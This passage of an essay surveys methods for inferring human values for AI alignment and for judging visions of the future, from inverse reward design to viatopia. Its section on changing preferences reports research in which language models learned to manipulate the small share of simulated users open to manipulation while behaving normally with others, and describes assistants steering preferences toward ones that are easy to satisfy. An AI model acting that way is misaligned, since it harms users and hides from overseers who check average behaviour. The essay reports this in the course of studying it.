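The figure of 0.3 is an illustration. It is close to the correlation Mathieu and Gosling found between forecasts and later feelings, but they measured it across people, and the correlation across futures may differ. People can surely tell a future with famine from one without it, so the correlation may be well above 0.3 across very different futures, though nobody has measured it for whole societies.

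### Treating a stated goal as evidence

One way to learn more from a vision is to ask what its author had in mind when she gave it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli, et al., 2017) develops this approach for robots. A robot's designer writes a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, and the robot tries to get the highest score. The paper proposes that the robot treat this rule as evidence of what the designer wants, not as the definition of it.

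In their example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks about lava, so her rule doesn't mention it, and then the robot meets some. The method has four steps:

1. Alice writes a goal with certain situations in mind.
2. The robot considers many goals that Alice might really have.
3. For each one, it works out how likely she would have been to write what she wrote if that were her real goal.
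4. It picks a plan that does tolerably well even under the least favorable of the goals that remain plausible.

The third step needs an assumption about how people write goals. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer tends to write rules that would produce good behavior, by her own real standards, in the situations she was thinking of:

P(stated goal | real goal) ∝ exp(β × real value of the behavior the stated goal produces in those situations),

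where a larger β means a more reliable designer. Alice was thinking of places without lava. In such places, a robot that hates lava and a robot that loves it behave identically, so her rule is no evidence either way.

A robot needs more than a representation of its own uncertainty. For example, it might have to choose between a short route that crosses lava and a long one that goes around it.

| Route | Lava costs 10 | Lava is harmless | Lava is worth 10 | Average | Worst case |
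|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | −5 | 5 | 15 | 5 | −5 |
| Long | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A robot that takes Alice literally chooses the short route, as does one that averages over the three possibilities. Only a robot that plans for the worst case takes the long route, which is why the fourth step is cautious.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a simulated grid where 5 percent of the squares in the test maps were lava. Their robots avoided lava much more reliably than robots that took the stated goal literally, even when they had no way to label it as lava. The task was harder when the robots first had to sort every square into dirt, grass or target, because they sometimes mistook lava for the target. Since the designers were also simulated, this early result shows that the inference can work if its assumptions hold, but it doesn't test whether people misstate their goals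 in the way the formula assumes.

The bookkeeper's vision doesn't mention everyday company, because she has always had it at the office. She could have given the same description whether she badly needs company or hardly cares about it. A system that reasoned like the robot would treat the value of company to her as unknown, and would ask her before arranging a life with little of it. This corrects for the fact that people quite often leave what they take for granted out of their stated visions.

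The method does much less to correct errors about the things she did think of. If she overrates the cello, the system will mostly keep her rating, because the formula treats her mistakes as random errors around the right answer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave systematic errors to future work. Designers could build a known bias into the formula, for example by assuming that people exaggerate how happy a change will make them, but they would first have to know how large the bias is for that person and that change.

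They acknowledge that caution also has a drawback. A robot that avoids everything its designer didn't consider will avoid an unexpected pot of gold along with the lava. That is tolerable when 5 percent of the squares are unfamiliar. In a society without paid work, nearly everything would be unfamiliar, and a system that assumed the worst about all of it would leave things as they are.

Asking more questions reduces the need for caution. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) extended the method by having the system question the designer. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) had designers write a separate goal for each of several environments, then combined them into one that should also work in others. An interviewer could similarly ask the bookkeeper to describe a good Tuesday in June, one in February, and one in a month when her husband is ill. She might well mention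 having company in the second or third description even if she left it out of the first.

### What people would want if they knew more

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed a much more ambitious correction in 2004, called coherent extrapolated volition. An advanced AI would act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". It would model people's minds, work out how their wishes would change under these improvements, and act on the wishes they would then share.

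In the simplest case, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is actually in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for box A but his volition is for box B, and a helpful friend would give him box B.

Most cases are harder, and Yudkowsky named three problems. The result may depend heavily on chance (he called this spread). A person's wishes may contradict one another even after she has thought them through (muddle). Or the result may be so far from her present wishes that she wouldn't recognize it as hers (distance). He wanted the AI to do less when spread and muddle were large, and to require less agreement for holding back than for acting.

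In principle, this method would correct nearly every error in a stated vision, including false beliefs, poor forecasts, missing details and confusion about means. It is a full-information theory of value applied to everyone at once, so it inherits the problems of those theories, such as results that depend on the order in which people learn things, and it has some additional problems of its own.

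One objection is that nobody could check the answer. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, object that the proposal treats people as black boxes whose wishes an AI must guess by observing and simulating them. Suppose the system reported that humanity, on reflection, would want to give up music. People today could not tell whether this was a deep discovery or a programming error. The further the answer is from what people want now, the more they could learn from it, but the less able they are to notice that it is wrong.

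People might also agree on little. The Primitivists and Futurists in the surveys of ideal societies, for example, might still disagree after a thousand years of thought. Yudkowsky's full definition also includes what people would want if they had "grown up farther together", which makes agreement more likely. But people who grow up together influence each other. If a Primitivist would have become a Futurist in different company, it isn't clear that this shows the Primitivist is wrong.

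The outcome also depends on whose wishes count. If the AI extrapolates only the wishes of living people, then animals and future generations depend on those people's goodwill. A large majority might also, even on reflection, want to treat a minority cruelly. The process removes false beliefs, which a defender would say usually underlie cruelty, but some cruelty could remain, and the high bar for positive action offers only partial protection.

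Yudkowsky later described his proposal as an ideal for a time when people can reliably give an AI very complicated goals, and he didn't recommend it for the first advanced systems. That seems right, because the proposal describes what success might look like more than how to achieve it, and no one has a procedure for its first step.

### Asking which values are wiser

Klingefjord and colleagues try to get some of the benefits of reflection from people as they are now. Their method, moral graph elicitation, has people improve on one another's values and makes the result open to inspection.

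One method defines a value narrowly, as a criterion that people use when they choose and care about for its own sake. Someone choosing a restaurant to reconnect with an old friend may look for one that is open and quiet enough for an intimate talk. Only the intimacy counts as a value, because being open is just a means to it. A word like "freedom" doesn't qualify, because two people who use it may look for quite different things when they choose.

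In the trial, 500 people, representative of Americans by age, sex and political affiliation, each picked one of three questions that a user might put to ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl is considering an abortion and asks what to do. In another, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework. The third asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January used. The process then went as follows:

1. A chatbot built on GPT-4 asked what ChatGPT should consider in its reply. If people answered with a slogan or a rule, it asked about choices they had made themselves and what they had paid attention to.
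2. It wrote the result on a "values card", which the person could edit. The system merged cards that expressed the same value.
3. GPT-4 wrote short stories in which someone moves from one value to another, and participants said whether the person had become wiser.
4. If a majority said yes, the system drew an arrow from the first value to the second for that kind of situation. The arrows together make up the moral graph.

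A value is wiser, in their sense, if it makes the older value unnecessary by clarifying what was important about it or balancing it with something else. The bookkeeper might begin with "have my days free" and later prefer "be available when my friends need me" because she has learned something about why she wanted free days.

Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, Google's original algorithm for ranking web pages, to find the winning values. Suppose most people judge value B wiser than value A, and most judge C wiser than B, but far more people saw the first comparison. A count of votes would put B first. PageRank passes B's support on to C and, with the usual settings, scores C at 0.47, B at 0.34 and A at 0.18. This makes sense only if "wiser" carries over from one step to the next. They assume that it does, with some evidence for a single step.

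The trial produced 85 values and 100 arrows, and the typical participant finished in 15 minutes. The arrows formed only one small loop, so people's judgments were largely consistent. Afterwards, 89.1 percent of participants felt well represented, and 89 percent thought their own value had ended up in a fair place, including people whose value others had judged less wise. The process also scored higher on every question about legitimacy than two comparison exercises in which people voted on short statements. Some of that may be because participants enjoyed talking with an attentive interviewer.

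Klingefjord and colleagues also hoped that the graph would rank experts' values highly without anyone deciding in advance who the experts were. "Informed Autonomy", the value named most often by women who had experience of considering an abortion, rose in the PageRank order as more people took part, while its rank by direct votes fell slightly. This is encouraging, but it is based on one value that came up in about 13 of 60 conversations (22 percent).

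The stories are the weakest part of the method. GPT-4 wrote them to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, and the researchers say more work is needed on how far a convincing story can sway people. One could test this by giving half the participants a story about someone moving from A to B, and the other half an equally well-written story about the reverse move. If both groups see a gain in wisdom, the arrows mostly reflect what GPT-4 can make plausible.

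The process of reaching agreement can also leave out part of what people believe. One participant began by writing that an abortion would be murder. By the end of her interview, she had a card called "Religious Adherence", about helping users live by their faith. The winning value in that part of the graph, "Faith-anchored personal growth", gives more weight to the user's own conscience. The interview did uncover something real, since she turned to the Bible when she had to make a hard decision. But her opening statement was also a claim that a fetus has a soul and that its life counts, and neither value includes that claim. This omission may be acceptable when deciding how a chatbot should speak to a frightened girl, but using the same method to decide what the law should be would leave out what people disagree about.

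The method corrects people's tendency to state slogans and means instead of ends. It does little to correct errors of prediction, because a value that people find wise in a story may work out badly in life. Klingefjord and colleagues add that the method may do poorly in situations very unlike any that people have been in, and many visions of the future describe such situations. They had also not yet trained a model on the graph, so the trial measured how people felt about the values, not about an AI that acted on them.

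### Public input to written rules

Developers have gone further with a simpler method, asking the public what rules a model should follow. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe what they believe was the first language model trained on rules from the public. They used Constitutional AI, an Anthropic technique in which a model judges which of two answers better fits a list of written principles, called a constitution, and training then favors that answer.

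The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, who had at least heard of generative AI. Participants used an online platform called Polis to vote on statements about how an AI should behave, and could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements. Moderators kept 275 of these after removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and proposals that a constitution couldn't put into effect.

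A simple majority was not enough for a statement to get in. Software sorted the voters into two groups according to how they voted, and scored each statement by multiplying the share who agreed in one group by the share who agreed in the other:

score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B).

The researchers accepted the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723. The score is the share of group A that agreed multiplied by the share of group B that agreed. Neither share can be more than 1, so at least 72.3 percent of each group had to agree for a statement to pass. If 95 percent of group A and 50 percent of group B agreed with a statement, it would score only 0.475 and fail, even though about 79 percent of all voters would have agreed with it, since group A was nearly twice the size of group B.

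*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. That description is a little harsh, because the scoring protects the smaller of the two groups. But the scoring doesn't protect people who are outnumbered within both groups, and they also have to live with the rules.

About half of the ideas in the public's constitution were also in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described what an AI should do than what it should avoid. The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitution.

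- It showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test.
- It gave fuller answers to contentious questions that evidence can settle. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists think it was real, while the other model declined to answer.
- It more often declined to give political opinions, and the opinions it did give matched those of American political groups slightly less well, by 2 to 3 percentage points for every group.

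The two models were about equally good at mathematics, general knowledge and being helpful. Raters saw a small difference in harmlessness, 22 points on the Elo scale used for chess players, which means one model would win about 53 percent of comparisons. The paper labels those scores inconsistently, so it is unclear which model did better.

The public's rules produced a model that sounded less like the public on political questions. This is consistent with what people had asked for, which was an impartial model rather than one that shares their views. A developer who had trained a model to imitate Americans' opinions, believing that Americans wanted this, would have got their vision wrong.

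It is less certain that the model follows the rules. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of this, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet studied how closely models trained this way follow specific principles. The constitution also has no rule for what to do when two principles conflict. Hired raters compared the models, so nobody asked the original participants whether the model was what they had in mind.

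Klingefjord and colleagues also object that a search for broad agreement rewards vagueness. One of the public's principles is to choose the response with "the most good qualities". Everyone can support that because they can read their own idea of a good quality into it, but it gives a model almost no guidance.

OpenAI has used public input to revise its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the document as evolving with experience and public feedback. In February 2025, OpenAI reported pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed examples of model behavior and proposed rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, described a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world. Respondents largely agreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI changed it in response to some of their disagreements. According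 to a summary by Longterm Wiki, OpenAI put off other proposals drawn from the disagreements and set the rest aside on grounds of principle or feasibility.

In this arrangement, the public advises the company, which makes the decisions. That may be a weakness for anyone who wants the public to be in charge, but it lets the company catch popular rules that would work out badly. Reacting to a model's actual answer is also easier than voting on an abstract sentence. However, only testing the models could show whether changing the document changed their behavior.

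Public input mainly corrects developers' mistaken assumption that everyone shares their vision. It also averages out individuals' random errors, but not the errors they share. Suppose each person's judgment of a rule is off by 1 point because of a common misconception, plus a random amount that is typically 2 points. The average of 1,000 people's judgments has a random error of only about 0.06 points, but it is still off by the shared 1 point. Many errors in visions of the future, such as overlooking what will stay the same, are shared, so a larger survey would only make people more confident in them.

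### When the system changes what people want

The methods described so far try to find wishes that people already have, but a system that talks to people every day can also change those wishes. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, a review of 172 papers, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) point out that AI agents may shape the development of human values as well as act on them.

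Standard methods for aligning AI assume that a person's preferences stay fixed. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) analyzes what happens when they don't. A system that aims to satisfy people's preferences can then succeed either by meeting the ones they have or by changing them to ones that are easier to meet.

Suppose the bookkeeper rates a life with music at 9 and evenings of short videos at 3, and developers score her AI assistant on how satisfied she says she is a year from now. The assistant could help her practice, which is slow and might bring her satisfaction to 7, or it could supply videos until she rates them at 8. Supplying videos would earn the higher score. The developers could use her present ratings instead, but then the assistant would also work against changes she has good reason to make. If she read about loneliness among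 people who stop work early and began to prefer short hours, the assistant would still steer her towards a life without work.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of scoring a system whose user can change. Each one either rewarded some influence that people would not want or was too cautious. For example, one lets a system act only if all of a person's possible selves, before and after any change, would prefer the result to being left alone. This rules out any influence the person's present self objects to. But some possible self will object to almost anything, so the system would rarely do much.

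A follow-up experiment by Marcus Williams, Carroll and others suggests that the worry is practical. They trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when no more than 2 percent of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else. A developer who looked only at average behavior could therefore miss the manipulation. Because the users were simulated, the experiment doesn't show how often this happens to real people.

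Companies also have evidence from what people click on, which is easier to collect than their wishes. Smitha Milli and colleagues (2025) compared the two on Twitter. In early 2023, they showed about 800 users posts chosen for them by Twitter's ranking, which was optimized for engagement such as replies and likes, and the most recent posts from accounts those users followed. For each post, users said how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see posts like it.

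Of the political posts the ranking chose, 62 percent expressed anger and 46 percent were hostile to the other political side, compared with 52 and 38 percent of the recent ones. Users did not prefer the political posts the ranking chose for them, although they liked its choices slightly better across all topics. Re-ranking the posts by what users said they wanted reduced the anger and hostility, but it also seemed to favor posts from the user's own side.

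This is good evidence that stated preferences contain information that clicks leave out. But it is an unusually easy case, because people were judging posts they had just read. The gentler feed also had a drawback, which was that users heard less from people they disagree with. Users had only said yes or no to individual posts, and nobody had asked them whether they wanted that change.

### Should preferences be the target?

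Some researchers, including Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), think the problem starts earlier, with the choice of preferences as the target. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the preference-based approach as assuming that preferences adequately represent people's values, that being rational means satisfying as many preferences as possible, and that training an AI on preference data is a sound way to make it safe.

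Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people often work out their preferences from their values when they have to choose, sometimes badly and sometimes without reaching a definite ranking. The bookkeeper may find free time and usefulness so different that she ranks neither a life of leisure nor a life of short working hours above the other, but doesn't consider them equally good either. A system that forces her answers onto a single scale would attribute to her a ranking she doesn't have.

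"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" suggests that an AI should follow standards that suit its role, rather than people's preferences, and that the people it affects should agree on those standards. Similarly, a good bookkeeper serves her clients within rules that clients, tax authorities and lenders can all accept, so she won't hide a client's income even if the client would like her to.

To find out how common the criticized approach is, Smart and colleagues read 94 papers on value alignment. They judged that 79 percent never define values, 82 percent use preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87 percent rely on some form of utility maximization. These figures probably overstate how common the approach is across the field. The researchers drew their sample from papers that cite four well-known works, most of which are about training models on human preferences, so papers that use preferences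 were likely to dominate. The readers also often disagreed. Two readers gave the same answer 75 percent of the time on whether a paper defines value, and only 53 percent of the time on whether its account of values was "thin" or "thick" (rooted in people's social context).

One reply from defenders of preferences is that the critics use the word too narrowly. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell uses "preferences" to cover everything a person cares about, including other people and the distant future. It is hard to find a value that isn't a preference in that sense, so the objection applies to crude data about preferences, such as choices between two chatbot answers, and not to preferences themselves. This is a fair point, but it doesn't help a developer who has only the crude data.

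A second reply is that standards for an AI's role still depend on preferences. People will presumably agree to the standards they prefer, and their ideas of a good AI assistant are stated visions too, so all the errors in such visions could turn up in the standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could answer that people know a lot about what makes a good assistant, doctor or accountant, and much less about what makes a good society, so they are at least being asked an easier question. That seems right for the jobs AI systems do now. It helps less with a system that is supposed to reshape the economy, because nobody has ever held that job and there are no standards for it.

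*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) recommends "thick" models of value, which fall between bare preferences and vague slogans. These models represent what people care about in enough detail to apply across situations. The paper presents moral graphs as an early example.

Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Constructing Alignment*, doubt that people can specify their values in advance. They argue that values are mostly tacit, so people recognize a violation when they run into one but couldn't have written the rule beforehand. For two weeks, 12 researchers kept a diary of moments when an AI research assistant's response didn't fit. The participants mostly recorded unexpected responses and breakdowns in tasks or social exchanges, rather than abstract ethical violations. In workshops afterward, they identified the values at risk in these moments, such as research integrity and sustainability.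 Their proposed remedies included not using the model and adding controls to adjust it.

Twelve people recruited through academic contacts can't show how the public would behave. But the approach corrects an error that the other methods mostly leave uncorrected, because people judge something they have experienced instead of predicting how they would feel about it. A bookkeeper who kept such a diary through her first winter without work would soon write that the house was too quiet. The diary would help her most if she could still return to her old job.

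## Whether to aim at a described future or keep options open

If stated visions are only partly reliable, it matters a lot whether people can undo a mistaken one. A bookkeeper who misses her old job may be able to get it back, but a country that has done away with paid work can't easily reverse course. Some writers conclude that societies should keep their options open rather than aim at any described future. Others reply that people rarely change anything unless they can picture something better.

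### Communities that people can leave

Robert Nozick made the best-known proposal for doing without a shared vision. In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he argues that no one kind of society could be best for people as different as Ludwig Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor and the baseball player Yogi Berra. He proposes a framework in which people form communities with others who want to live as they do, and a minimal state protects everyone's right to leave. A community may ban private property or require daily prayer, since its members have chosen to live that way.

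Nozick reaches this conclusion through a thought experiment. You can create any world you like, but its inhabitants can create worlds too, and they will leave yours if they would rather live in one of their own. If you design a world in which everybody waits on you, the others will soon leave. A world is stable only if nobody in it can imagine another stable world they would prefer. He argues that people in a stable world get roughly what their presence is worth to the others, because a group that offered them less would lose them to one that offered more.

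Under this framework, nobody has to predict whether communal child care will suit them, because they can try it and leave if it doesn't. But free exit favors some ideals over others. Even if most members like equal pay, for example, it is hard to sustain when high earners can leave, as many kibbutzim found.

The freedom to leave a community is also of little use to people who have nowhere else to go. Nozick grants that moving is hard in the real world, and that some communities may keep their children ignorant of the alternatives. A woman of sixty who grew up in a strict religious community, and has no savings or qualifications, may be free to leave but find that no other community will take her. Some visions also depend on people outside the community. For example, a village that wants a clean river needs the town upstream to keep it clean too.

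### One problem at a time

Karl Popper's objection to utopias in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) is mainly about how people learn from mistakes. He attacks "utopian engineering", in which reformers settle on a blueprint for the whole society and then look for the means to build it. He prefers "piecemeal engineering", in which they look for the worst present evils and change one institution at a time.

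If a new health insurance system works badly, the damage is limited and the reformers have a fair idea of the cause. But if they change property, schools and family life together and people end up miserable, nobody can tell which change was to blame. Popper adds that people agree more readily about evils than about ideals, and that rebuilding a society takes so long that those who finish it may no longer want what those who started it wanted.

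He also thinks a blueprint for everyone requires a few people to hold great power, and powerful people hear few complaints. This makes it much harder to check a vision by asking people about it later. If the planners punish their critics, everyone will say they are glad of the new society, so their endorsement will be worthless as evidence.

Piecemeal reform can go wrong too. A town council that widens the main road whenever traffic gets bad may make a sensible decision each time and still end up with a town where people can't walk to the shops. Somebody with a picture of the town they wanted might have noticed the problem earlier. Popper could accept this, since he allows reformers to have an ideal in mind and objects only to using it as a plan.

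### One flaw in a wonderful future

Popper feared what people would do in pursuit of an ideal, while the philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill worry that the ideal itself may be worth much less than it seems. "No Easy Eutopia", an essay in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond it, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals hardly suffer. This future is close to the freedom utopia that did best in Karnofsky's survey, and the people living in it would presumably endorse it.

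One of Moorhouse and MacAskill's main examples of a hidden flaw is the treatment of digital beings, software minds that may matter morally and could come to outnumber humans. If the law treats them as property, most of the beings in this society may be much worse off than they could have been, even though every human is content. If the law gives them the vote, they may multiply until they control nearly everything, and almost everything worthwhile could be lost on views that prize distinctively human values. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't say which policy is right. They argue that often no option leads to a great outcome on most reasonable moral views, and that people might never notice they had chosen badly.

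To explain how one flaw could cost so much, they suggest that the value of a future may be more like a product of several factors than a sum. They give the scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average is 0.78, but the product is only 0.02. In their simplest model there are N independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the expected value of the future is

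(1/2)^N.

With five factors, that is about 0.03. A future better than three quarters of the alternatives scores 0.034, while one in the top thousandth scores 0.48, about fourteen times as much.

These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. A society that notices one moral error may be good at noticing others, so the factors could rise and fall together. If they were always equal, the expected value with five factors would be 0.17. If instead the worst flaw could only lower a factor to 0.8, it would be about 0.59. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a flawed future to the life of someone for whom everything is going well except for severe depression. Some flaws are surely that damaging, but others may spoil very little, like having no ear for music. The model doesn't determine which kind a given flaw is.

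Moorhouse and MacAskill measure value on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1. A future is worth 0.4 if it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 40 percent chance of the best future and a 60 percent chance of extinction. So if the common-sense utopia is worth less than 0.5, a coin toss between the best future and extinction is better than having that utopia for certain. Many people would find this absurd. Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that their view isn't intuitively obvious, and add that someone could think the gamble better but still wrong to take on other people's behalf.

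One could object that value has a ceiling, and that a hundred billion happy people already get most of the way there. They reply that a ceiling may not help much. Suppose the ceiling is 1, a common-sense utopia around one star gets halfway to it, and bad things are tallied separately but count just as heavily. A civilization spread over 10²² stars would score almost 1 for its good parts. But if one part in 10²² were bad, that would be a whole star system's worth of bad things, which would subtract 0.5. Adding up good and bad before applying the ceiling avoids this, but then a tiny shift in the balance can turn a future no better than extinction into a nearly ideal one. This is a difficulty for a theory of value that has to cover galaxies, but it seems much less pressing for someone whose vision is about the next hundred years on Earth.

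A future can also achieve only a small part of its possible value and still be far better than the present. A reply in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against thinking of such futures as barren. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect that the common-sense utopia would disappoint people. It concerns what they would want on full reflection, and MacAskill suggests this reading for those who doubt there are objective moral facts. Anyone who shares Carlsmith's doubt that reflection leads to a single answer will also doubt that there is a single narrow set of futures to aim for.

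### A place to steer from

If the best future is hard to recognize, people could still try to get into a good position to look for it. MacAskill's essay *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) defines a viatopia as "an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". He compares this approach to that of a teenager who has no idea what she wants to do but knows that a good education will keep her options open.

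His provisional list for a viatopia includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, a very low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. He also wants many futures to remain possible, people to reflect on their values, and better arguments to win out over time. Like extrapolated volition, viatopia leaves the destination to later reflection, but society does the reflecting as it goes along, instead of an AI.

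MacAskill rejects utopianism because past utopias have often looked appalling to later generations. He thinks piecemeal reform is also inadequate for the arrival of AI far more capable than people, because many huge problems will come at once. In his view, the rule of solving the most urgent problem first doesn't settle whether developers should speed up to cure diseases sooner or slow down so that people have time to become wiser and better coordinated. A follower of Popper might answer that it does, since an irreversible error is among the most urgent problems.

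Viatopia is itself a vision of a good society, though a less detailed one. Stein's *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill* describes MacAskill's earlier case for keeping the "molten glass" of human values fluid, so that later generations can shape it with better insight. Someone who wants a Religious utopia may believe that the important insights arrived long ago, and a Primitivist won't want material abundance. Reason's review of the same earlier book is titled *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, a description that would also fit viatopia. MacAskill could fairly reply that most visions need peace and some knowledge, but people disagree about the value of open debate and a wide range of possible futures.

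Some choices also can't be postponed. If a society delays deciding what rights digital beings should have while companies create billions of them, it has in practice decided to treat them as property for now.

### What imagining an ideal does to people

One argument for describing an ideal future is that doing so gets people to act. Julian Fernando and colleagues tested this in *Functions of Utopia* (2018). In one experiment, 201 Americans either wrote about their own ideal society before answering questions or only answered the questions. On a scale from 1 to 7, the writers averaged 4.8 for willingness to take actions such as volunteering or donating for social change, compared with 4.3 for the others. The writers were also less satisfied with their society and thought it less fair, by about half a standard deviation on each measure.

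A second experiment, with 197 people, ruled out the possibility that any writing task would have the same effect. People who described only their ideal society, or described it before describing present society, were more willing to work for change than people who wrote about an ordinary day or only about present society. Those who described present society before the ideal were no more willing than these comparison groups. Perhaps people need the ideal in mind before the present starts to look inadequate.

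In *Envisioning Change*, Badaan, Akil and colleagues (2022) reported evidence that imagining a better society can strengthen people's intentions to act together. They proposed that it does this by giving people hope and making them think more abstractly, so that a distant ideal feels closer to the present. But Fernando and colleagues point out that the task described a green society with a diverse population, which people on the left tend to favor. Some of the effect may come from that content rather than from utopian thinking itself.

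Later experiments on climate change make the effect look less dependable. In *The Future Will Be Green, or Not at All*, Daysh, Thomas and colleagues (2024) had Americans spend about five minutes imagining a future in which people had dealt with climate change, or one in which they hadn't. The table gives their average intention to take climate action, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Task | First study | Second study |
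|---|---|---|
| Imagine a good future | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Imagine a bad future | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Think about the present climate | not included | 3.9 |
| No task | 3.6 | 3.4 |

In the first study, people who had imagined a good future scored higher. In the second, they scored lower than people who had thought about the present climate, though with about a hundred people in each group, a gap that small could be due to chance. In both studies, Daysh and colleagues found that imagining a good future raised hope, and that more hopeful people intended to do more. But all of these experiments measured intentions within minutes, and people often intend to volunteer and then don't.

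The content of the ideal also seems to matter. In experiments that Kashima and Fernando summarize, people who liked a Green utopia were more likely to donate to an environmental charity, while liking a Sci-Fi utopia made no difference to donations. The comparison is a little unfair, since the charity had no obvious connection with space travel. In *Greens or space invaders*, Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues also found that the Green utopia encouraged environmental goals partly because people thought ordinary citizens could help bring it about.

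An ideal can be useful even if people would not like the society they imagined. It motivates them by making the present look worse and giving them something to do about it, and a mistaken ideal can do both, as *Walden Two* did for the founders of Twin Oaks. Psyche's *We need the toolkit of utopian thinking, now more than ever* defends utopias as a way to criticize and rethink politics rather than as plans for a perfect society.

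### When nothing needs doing

Describing an ideal future can also reveal problems with it before anybody pursues it. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a "solved world", where technology can do practically everything better than people can. He uses it to ask what would be left to value there, and doesn't offer it as a plan.

Technology could replace paid work, and it could also remove the practical purpose of much of what people do in their free time. A drug could replace exercise, and software could do a man's shopping if it predicted his taste better than he could. The bookkeeper wants to practice the cello, but in a solved world she could have the skill installed in her brain overnight, so she would no longer need to spend an hour on scales to learn it.

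Bostrom thinks a good deal could survive. People would still have pleasure and rich experiences, and could do things for their own sake. They could also adopt artificial purposes, as golfers do when they agree to get a ball into a hole using only clubs, or purposes that depend on other people or on traditions. If three friends want to play quartets with the bookkeeper and all four agree to learn without implants, she has a reason to practice, and no machine can do it for her.

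Gardeners already grow tomatoes that cost more than the ones in the shop, so the bookkeeper's garden might survive quite well. But Bostrom also distinguishes feeling bored from living a monotonous life. Technology could switch off the feeling, while the monotony might continue unnoticed. A woman who had edited out her boredom would report excellent moods even if she did the same jigsaw for a century. Whether that would be a bad life depends on what one thinks matters besides feelings.

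Low ratings of concrete utopias suggest that many readers would dislike a solved world however well it is described. Describing an ideal future is still useful to someone who wants both an end to all drudgery and a life in which others need her, because she may not have noticed that these could conflict.

### Waiting, and who gets to decide

People who prefer to keep options open also have to consider who would die during a delay. Roughly 60 million people die each year. If a faster route to advanced medicine would prevent a third of those deaths, ten extra years of deliberation would mean 200 million more deaths. Suppose the delay also reduced the risk of a permanent moral disaster by one percentage point, in a world of 10 billion people. It would then spare an expected 100 million people in every later generation. Apart from the annual death toll, these numbers are invented, but careful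 people could disagree about such a choice because it depends on how many generations they count and how bad they think the disaster is compared with an early death. A man of eighty with cancer gets nothing from the options that a delay preserves. MacAskill accepts that people have special obligations to those alive now, and that good long-run outcomes are only one part of morality.

The danger in aiming at a described ideal is that someone makes it permanent. Fernando and colleagues cite research that traces the violence of the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge partly to visions of how to organize society. Kibbutz founders also had a detailed vision, but members could vote to change it. Whether people can change a vision once they are living under it seems to matter more than how detailed it is.

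A society could therefore aim at something specific and still protect itself. MacAskill lists explicitly temporary commitments among the ways to keep options open. A city whose residents dream of short working hours could adopt a three-day week for five years, require employers to keep full-time posts available, and end the scheme unless residents vote to renew it. Residents would then be voting from experience, although they might choose to renew the scheme partly because they had got used to it.
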